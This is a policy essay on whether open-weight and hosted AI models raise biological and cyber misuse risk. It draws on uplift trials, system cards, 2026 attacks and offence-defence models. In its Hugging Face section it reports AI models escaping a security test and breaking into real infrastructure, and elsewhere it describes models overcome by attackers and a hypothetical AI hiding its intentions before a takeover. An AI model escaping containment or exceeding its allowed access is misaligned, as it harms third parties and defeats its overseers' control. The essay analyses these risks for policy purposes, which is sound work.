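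Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only routine laboratory skills, which people pick up in days or months, and not expert judgment, which takes years. They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials provided. If routine skills are enough, eight weeks was not long enough for most participants to learn them.

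Differences between the tasks also explain most of the gap between this trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found a fourfold effect. A model can do most of the work in a computer task, leaving the novice only to pass on the answer, but a novice at a lab bench has to understand the answer, carry it out, and recognize when something has gone wrong. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, because participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

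### Newer models and better-trained users

No published laboratory trial has tested novices using the models of late 2026. Most of what we know about these models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. It states the CB-1 judgment quite firmly in the summary, but later acknowledges that it is hard to be sure and that it is assuming the worst as a precaution.

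The evidence behind these judgments is mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long computer-based virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert useful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero. With panels this small, replacing one reviewer could change the result. When Anthropic's science fellows used the model to design a dangerous agent, reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible.

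The reviewers also noticed that the model tended to start with optimistic plans and guesses at figures, but readily revised its advice when someone objected. People who knew enough to object therefore got better answers, while others carried the errors forward.

Trained people seem to gain more from a model than novices do, at least on difficult work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes scientists from neighbouring fields using AI to work in a subject they don't know. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a later trial of 33 trained biologists, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI has also worked with a biosecurity start-up to improve a harmless, standard laboratory technique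 using suggestions from GPT-5, which people with laboratory experience could put into practice.

The greater danger may therefore come from AI's help to capable teams, which the novice trials don't measure. Raising one capable team's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds far more risk than raising the chances of a thousand novices from one in a million to ten in a million each, even though the novices' chances rise tenfold. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It considered the weaker Sonnet 5 to be of limited help to unskilled attackers but was less certain how much the model might speed up people with expertise. We would learn more about this danger from a trial like Active Site's but with trained biologists than from another trial with undergraduates.

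Some of the most striking results lack a comparison group. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an expert in using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, which may be true, but nobody attempted it that way.

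Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a similar exercise from November, in which some teams worked on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he is not convinced that exercises like this one would catch a sudden jump in capability before it mattered.

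Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to carry out a design task from beginning to end, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

The second objection is therefore weaker than it was, though nobody has refuted it. Nobody has published evidence of a novice completing the whole process with a model's help, even with a harmless virus and a laboratory provided. But the only large trial to test this in a laboratory used models that are now more than a year old, and it could easily have failed to detect a doubling in the novices' success rate.

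### "The people who want this lack the patience"

The sceptics' remaining objection is that violent people won't spend months on biology, even with an expert tutor. Laboratory trials provide little evidence on this. In the Active Site trial, 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but they were volunteers who received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. A better tutor would also shorten the work. The six days that AI users saved on growing cells are a small example.

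Records of what people ask hosted models could eventually provide better evidence. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that worried the company. Five cases cannot show who is likely to attempt an attack, and a scientist doing risky research may not want to hurt anyone. But these scientists had training and presumably some patience, so the objection would give little reassurance about them. It remains plausible for the disturbed loner, but there is still almost no evidence about such people.

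### Which of these results apply to open-weight models?

The studies with human participants relied almost entirely on hosted models, so they provide little direct evidence about open-weight models. The main evidence on open-weight models comes from tests without human participants. In one, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. In another, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than competing American models did.

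The Active Site trial is nonetheless a fair guide to what a novice could do with an open-weight model today. Its participants used hosted models with the safety classifiers switched off, so they were in roughly the same position as someone running a downloaded model at home. One of the models was o3, which an open-weight model had matched in general ability by January 2026. The best open-weight models have improved a good deal since then, so the trial probably understates what they can do now.

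Whether a model was hosted or open-weight made less difference in 2025 than one might expect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Developers have since strengthened those safeguards. As safeguards on hosted models improve, an unguarded open-weight model of similar ability adds more risk.

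That makes Anthropic's judgments about its hosted models relevant to open-weight ones. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". On Raschka's general index, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, matches a closed model released in early September. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at biology as it is in general, people can already download something close to what Anthropic thinks it must guard. But general scores are a poor guide to any one subject, so it may not be. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same virology tasks, with its refusals removed, would be a much cheaper way to find out than another eight weeks in the laboratory.

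## What has the spread of AI hacking tools done so far?

Hacking is a better test of the argument than biology because attackers already use AI and some of their victims report what happened. Researchers can also run a whole attack safely by building an imitation of a company's network, telling a model to break in, and seeing how far it gets.

### How good are the models?

Until April 2026 no model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take people about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The network had no active defences in either test.

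AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and a security firm and a government agency helped design and check its protections. AISI gave each model a goal but planted no way in, so the model had to find its own route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

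| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(A fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.) If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than one in twenty.

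The conditions favoured the attacker, however. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems to respond to the break-in. Its software lacked recent updates, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also smaller and tidier than a real company's, with no cloud services and no employees using it.

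AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But when a model carries out the whole attack, a novice should get about the same result as an expert who gives it the same goal. The model therefore raises the novice's chance of success by close to its entire success rate. In the Active Site biology trial, by contrast, the novices still had to do the laboratory work themselves.

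*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Both Astra models are hosted, so ordinary users have to get past the safeguards that AISI removed. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, as Barry estimated in October, people could download something comparable by about the middle of 2027, though that date is very uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten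 that projection too.

### What have attackers done?

For most of 2026, real attacks did not keep up with the test results. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but that in late September observers had yet to see a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) gave much the same account in early November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

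Three weeks later, however, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The rise had therefore been under way for about two months when the agency announced it. That counts against Alexander's hope that small AI-assisted attacks will alert governments in time, though two months might be quick enough if the attacks stay small.

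Much of the concern is about Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets the model work through an attack. A Chinese engineer published it in August 2026. By November, both criminals and governments were using it, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The FBI warned that Artex let people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once, and that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

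Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints that alert, which includes some of the few published figures on damage. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised a cloud backup service and used it to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

Japan has the most striking figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but nobody has published how many. Reports can also increase faster than break-ins, since one break-in at a company that serves hundreds of others may produce hundreds of reports.

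Some security companies are turning away clients because they can't handle the number of incidents. They blame AI, but not everyone in the industry agrees (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to the whole class of such tools, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the announcement gives no count of incidents and names no victims, and adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

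None of this required new kinds of attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so an alert defender can usually detect them. This makes the lack of defenders in AISI's test more important, because a security team might have noticed the Astra models long before they finished. The officials warn that future tools may be quieter.

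### How much of this comes from open-weight models?

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models without permission. The agency doesn't estimate how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) has the clearest evidence about open-weight models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described attackers using older models such as DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, someone gave a model very basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a hosted service, so attackers who used it may not have relied on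 the open weights.

Attackers also misuse hosted models directly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizing a year of Anthropic's misuse reports, describes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into an autonomous attack platform. Counting known cases would make hosted models look worse than they are, because nobody monitors open-weight models on private machines. The more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models for that reason.

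Artex is open-source software that works with any language model. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept it in circulation. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The removal did not stop Artex from spreading, though some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate security testers.

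The same would be true of a dangerous open-weight model. But a rule against open-weight models would not have stopped Artex, and some attackers would have switched to resold access to hosted models. Developers can close the accounts behind that access if they find them, so switching would probably have made the attacks somewhat harder. Nobody has measured how much harder, so the marginal risk of open-weight models in these attacks is unknown.

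Loui's account also suggests that a model can become more dangerous long after its release. The attackers he describes got useful results from old models because somebody had built better software around them. Developers can't test a model at release with software that hasn't been built yet.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to examine it and found two critical flaws. They reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers, who issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

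Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The fear was justified because a fix shows an attacker what was wrong, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox exploits. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

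By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), SC Media UK said it had found no reports of mass exploitation. Five days is a short time, and some victims take months to discover a break-in. It is also hard to know why the feared mass attacks had not happened. Websites may have installed the fixes quickly enough, the temporary restrictions may have helped, or attackers may have been less prepared than people thought.

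Still, AI helped defenders first in this case. They found the flaws, told the maintainers and got a fix out before any known mass attack. The order mattered because criminals could have used the same models to find the same flaws. Whether defenders will usually find flaws first depends on the balance between attack and defence.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

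OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, according to IT Pro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The intrusion had looked like the first big success for a criminal with an AI agent until OpenAI admitted five days later that its own models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model, to which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the intrusion.

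The incident is poor evidence that wide access causes harm, because no criminal took part and the public had no access to the model that did most of the hacking. If anything, it shows that a closed laboratory can cause harm even when no outsider uses its models. It was not the only such accident. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

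The Hugging Face intrusion is much better evidence about capability. An AI system got into a working company that detected the intrusion and responded, largely with AI of its own, whereas Zero Energy was an imitation with nobody defending it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the moves were familiar and only the speed and autonomy were new. That fits the NCSC's description of the autumn attacks. It also means that a model can be dangerous without inventing anything, as long as real networks contain old weaknesses.

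### Many bounded harms or one catastrophe?

The known attacks of 2026 fall far short of mass harm. Having personal information stolen can be miserable, and an attack on a healthcare organization could endanger patients, but the theft of 67,000 people's data is not comparable to an epidemic or a long national blackout. The harm from these attacks is bounded, meaning that each attack affects a limited number of victims and then stops.

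The United States had several major outages in November. Microsoft 365 failed, the aviation authority halted flights nationwide for hours, and customers of several large banks had trouble too. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking these outages to Artex, and officials had not attributed any of them to cyberattacks. CyberScoop notes that some appear to have come partly from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. If so, the rush to defend against AI-assisted hacking disrupted more lives that month than any known AI-assisted attack did.

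Many limited harms can add up to the same expected cost as a rare catastrophe. If 10,000 attacks a year cost $100,000 each, the total is $1 billion, which is also the expected annual cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe with a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. Officials would see the attacks in the statistics every year and could tell whether a new policy reduced them. But the catastrophe would have about a 90% chance of not happening in a given century, so they could easily conclude that the risk was imaginary.

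The hacking figures are therefore weak evidence for or against a risk of catastrophe. They show that AI has made ordinary attacks quicker and cheaper, but even a hundred times as many thefts would be a serious problem without being a step towards mass killing. Most attackers want money or secrets, which they can't get from a society that has collapsed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

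A cyberattack could become a catastrophe if many essential services shared one weakness, because a single attacker could then harm thousands of them at once. PHP2Shell was frightening because so many websites depend on PHP. The backup-service attack also exploited a shared weakness on a much smaller scale, as did an attack in November that put malicious code on the websites of at least 178 organizations through a shared supplier. But stealing data from many websites is much easier than shutting down a power grid and keeping it down, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to do that to a grid.

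### How far does this carry over to biology?

Artex is the most worrying case so far for anyone concerned about biological attacks. Attackers were using it worldwide within about three months of its publication, it helped people with little expertise, and removing it didn't work. There is no obvious reason to expect that an equally effective tool for biological attacks would spread more slowly among the people who wanted it.

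But such a tool would be much harder to make. A hacking model can carry out the attack itself, and a failure costs little. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. Suppose that each attempt had only a 5% chance of success and that the attempts were independent. Someone with time for 60 would very probably succeed eventually, while someone doing slow laboratory work might have time for five:

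$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 95\%\qquad\qquad 1-0.95^{5}\approx 23\%$$

Hackers and bioterrorists also differ in number and motive. Hacking was already a large criminal business before AI, so thousands of customers were waiting for a better tool. Very few people have attempted biological terrorism, and it offers no comparable way to make money. We'd expect hacking to rise sharply when it gets easier, because many people already want to do it. That rise is weak evidence of how many people would try to start a plague.

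The low death toll from hacking is not much comfort either. Companies can fix a software flaw within days and restore stolen or damaged files from backups, but a contagious disease would keep spreading and killing people while researchers worked on a vaccine.

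## Does giving everyone AI protect as much as it endangers?

Supporters of wide access to AI argue that the tools attackers could misuse also go to everyone who might stop an attack or repair the damage, and that these people vastly outnumber the attackers. If they are right, defence will improve enough to cancel the danger, and wide access might even make the world safer.

### Dr. Evil and the Model T bomb

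When Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015, they argued that wide access to AI would protect against its misuse. At a dinner beforehand, they had discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because the systems could act as checks on one another, according to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", as quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023).

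Levy asked whether OpenAI would also be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that people already restrain a Dr. Evil because most of them are good and can act together. He expected many AIs to restrain bad actors in the same way. He was more afraid of a Dr. Evil who had the only powerful AI, with nothing to counteract it.

The best version of this argument is that one person's defensive work can protect everybody else. A researcher who finds a software flaw and reports it protects everyone who installs the fix, and with more people looking, somebody is more likely to find the flaw before an attacker does. Outnumbering attackers isn't enough by itself. If one user in a million wants mass harm, most of the other 999,999 are using AI for things like homework, not for defensive work such as detecting outbreaks.

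Scott Alexander answered within the month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake in building it blows up the whole hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

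The story shows that spreading a technology widely can be a terrible way to prevent a monopoly. It doesn't show that this is true of AI, which, unlike a bomb, can find and repair weaknesses in others of its kind. Alexander was less worried about Dr. Evil than about "Dr. Amoral", a careless developer who would download other people's research and build an AI that nobody could control. He thought OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress turned out to be slow and AIs easy to control.

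Alexander has since revised part of this. In a footnote to his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. They didn't yet know how much computing power training would take. People who download a model can use it, but they can't turn it into the next leading model. This makes Dr. Amoral less of a worry, but it doesn't help against Dr. Evil, because he only needs to use the model.

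### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks spreading power isn't enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) instead proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack, and choosing ones that don't need a central authority to run them.

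He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, filters in buildings remove much of it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay home when they test positive. The disease dies out in two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

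Buterin disagrees with people who want to decentralize AI without favouring defence. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, the world will face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent power by promising protection. On this view, Musk's plan succeeds only if enough of the people it empowers build defences. Big Think, explaining the idea, recommends funding vaccine platforms before the next pandemic and having outbreak monitoring in place before the tools for engineering pathogens become cheap.

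*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, argues that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need "access to models with comparable capabilities" (quoted from NVIDIA's copy). Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that broad access doesn't necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and that he thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

The letter is right that a defender with a much worse model than the attacker is at a serious disadvantage. That is a reason to give defenders good models, but it supports giving them to everyone only if defenders can't get them any other way. Some defenders already use hosted models, including the researchers who found the PHP flaws in October with models from OpenAI and Google. But hosted models can refuse legitimate security work, and a defender who needs an answer during an attack can't wait for a developer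 to approve an exception.

Defenders don't always need the best model either. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published Mythos results with smaller, cheaper models. This helps small companies that have a security team, but attackers can buy the same models.

### What sets the balance between attack and defence?

The offence-defence balance is roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One traditional measure is cost. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and the defender is in a good position.

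The offence-defence balance can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how tempting it is to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defence either way. That is sensible advice for deciding which defences to fund, but anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which side the release will help more.

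*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures this for hacking by comparing what a little more AI does for each side:

$$R=\frac{\text{extra insecurity from one more unit of the attacker's AI}}{\text{insecurity removed by one more unit of the defender's AI}}$$

If R is below 1, giving each side the same small amount of additional AI makes the defender safer. The attacker's AI can do damage both by strengthening attacks and by making the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is zero while the defender has no AI and grows as the defender comes to depend on it. Measuring R before the defender adopts AI could therefore make the defender's prospects look better than they are.

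Speed matters as well as cost. Suppose an attacker has to get past ten defences, and the defender takes as long on average to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one defence. If the times vary randomly, the attacker has about an even chance at each defence, and about one attack in 1,024 gets through all ten. A thousand attacks would then have a 62% chance of producing at least one breach. If the defender became twice as fast, the attacker's chance at each defence would fall to one in three, and the chance of a breach in a thousand attacks would fall below 2%. Attackers would need about 58 times as many attempts to restore the original risk.

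*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) concludes that it is unclear whether AI will speed up attackers or defenders more. Defenders have an advantage because they can deliberately slow attacks down, for example by locking accounts, limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alarms.

The example also shows that defense is harder when one successful attack is enough to cause mass harm. A thief who steals one company's files harms that company, and other companies can learn from the breach. But if a single breach would release a plague, the defender has to stop all thousand attacks.

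Protection also depends on who pays for it. Large technology firms can afford the best defences, which also partly protect their customers, such as people who own Apple devices or companies that run their services on Google's computers. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that many of these customers also use software they wrote themselves, which nobody else will protect. A hospital with an old booking system may have access to an excellent AI model but nobody with time to use it.

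Some organizations also underspend on security because other people would suffer much of the damage. Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give them a reason to secure it even if they didn't expect to be the main victims.

### Can AI help attackers first and defenders later?

Even if AI helps attackers now, more of it might eventually help defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. One of their models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

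Suppose that a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side's discoveries are random and unrelated to the other's, the expected number of zero days is

$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws, and two sides that make equal efforts, the results are:

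| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further effort helps defenders, because fewer flaws are left that only attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, so they might make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

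The improvement may come late. When each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws, the attacker still has nine zero days and may need only one. If both sides keep making equal efforts, each has to find about 99 flaws before the attacker can expect to have just one zero day.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers add them all the time, and AI that helps people write more software may lead them to add more. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

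It is probably too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which they think may happen more often with highly optimized tools than with people. This is the best support for the industry letter, because if both sides use the same model, a defender who runs it first will find many of the flaws an attacker would have found. This works only if defenders have the model and use it in time.

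Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but didn't extend the line along the Belgian border, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. In both models, defence eventually wins because the attacker has a limited number of places to attack and the defender can cover nearly all of them.

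They doubt that missile defence works this way. So Joy may have been right to see no hope for a missile shield, but wrong to infer that every other kind of shield would fail.

The result also means that the same improvement in AI can help one defender and hurt another. A company that already finds most of its flaws may become safer, while better tools still mainly help those attacking the hospital with the old booking system. An average of the two would hide this difference, and attackers can choose to target the hospital.

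### A software flaw and a plague

A software flaw is close to the best case for wide access, because one programmer can write a fix that millions of computers can install at almost no extra cost. The fix can expose the flaw to attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed, and some organizations will take months to install it. But everyone who installs it is permanently protected against that flaw. Amodei sees some hope that, with proper investment, defence could keep up with AI hacking or even get ahead of it.

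He is much less hopeful about biology. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so an attacker gets millions of copies without further effort, while defenders have to detect it and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, which they rarely do, much of the damage happens before they can help.

Suppose an outbreak starts with one infection and the number doubles every four days. After 40 days there are about 1,000 infections, and after 80 days about a million. A defender who cut the response time from 80 days to 40 would face about a thousandth as many cases. AI could help a great deal by detecting an outbreak sooner or designing a vaccine faster, but it can't do much to speed up making the doses and persuading people to take them.

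Equal access to AI may not advance laboratory work on defence as much as work on attack. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a very capable protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model, because finding the cure can be the harder problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. It also warns that AI developed for defence can speed up attacks.

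The best hope for biological defence is protection that works before anyone has identified the pathogen. An outbreak grows rapidly if each infected person infects three others. Air filters that prevented half of these infections would reduce that number to 1.5. Masks and staying at home would then need to prevent just over a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. This is roughly how the pandemic in Buterin's story ends. Such measures would resemble a software fix, because one installation would protect against many airborne diseases.

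Amodei also supports work on air purification and faster vaccines, and accepts that they could eventually shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he expects to rely mainly on preventing attacks. Air filters require money, factories and electricians, which giving everyone a chatbot does not provide. Better software security doesn't compensate either, because it doesn't protect people from biological viruses.

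Musk's claim is therefore plausible for software in the long run and weak for contagious diseases, at least with the defences that exist today.

### How much can society do with the lead time?

Defenders can use the months before a capability appears in downloadable models to prepare for it. A developer whose new model is unusually good at finding software flaws could let the maintainers of important programs use it first. By the time an open-weight model caught up, the maintainers would already have fixed many of the flaws it could find.

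Leading developers also keep an advantage after a capability spreads, because they have better models and can run them on a larger scale. This may be enough to defend against attackers with weaker models, but Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why it might not be. Some capabilities may favour attack so strongly that a better model can't make up for it. Progress in a field may also approach a ceiling, where a better model gains little or nothing. The leaders would then have hardly any advantage left, and safety would depend on whether the capability favoured attack or defence.

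The lead also has to be long enough. For hacking, it is about six months, so a company that needs eight months to update its systems will be exposed for two months, and the next new capability will start another race. Six months is enough to fix a great many software flaws, but improving the air in most of the world's buildings would probably take years, so work on biological defences has to begin well before a model makes them urgent.

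Buterin found a version of this objection the most compelling criticism of his original essay. If extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build all the defences, and people would also have to slow the dangerous technology. He would start with legal liability. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would contain hardware that stops them working unless three international bodies renew their permission every week.

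Such a pause would delay new models and give defenders more time. It would do less about models that people had already downloaded, because Buterin would deliberately exempt consumer computers, and the smaller open-weight models would keep running on them.

### Should governments wait for a small disaster?

Alexander would wait before restricting open-weight models. In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, he cites the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, or even overreacting. He concludes that campaigning for early restrictions is thankless and takes a lot of resources, so he would do so only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

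By this test, he thinks people should prepare early for a superintelligent AI that might try to take over. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster first. Criminals with open-weight models, by contrast, would cause billions of dollars in damage, everyone would panic, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

The hacking of autumn 2026 partly supports Alexander. Attacks increased without becoming catastrophic, and security agencies noticed. But by early December the agencies had responded with warnings and advice, not the ban he expects. The known damage was still well short of the billions he has in mind, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that officials can see a problem growing without taking drastic measures.

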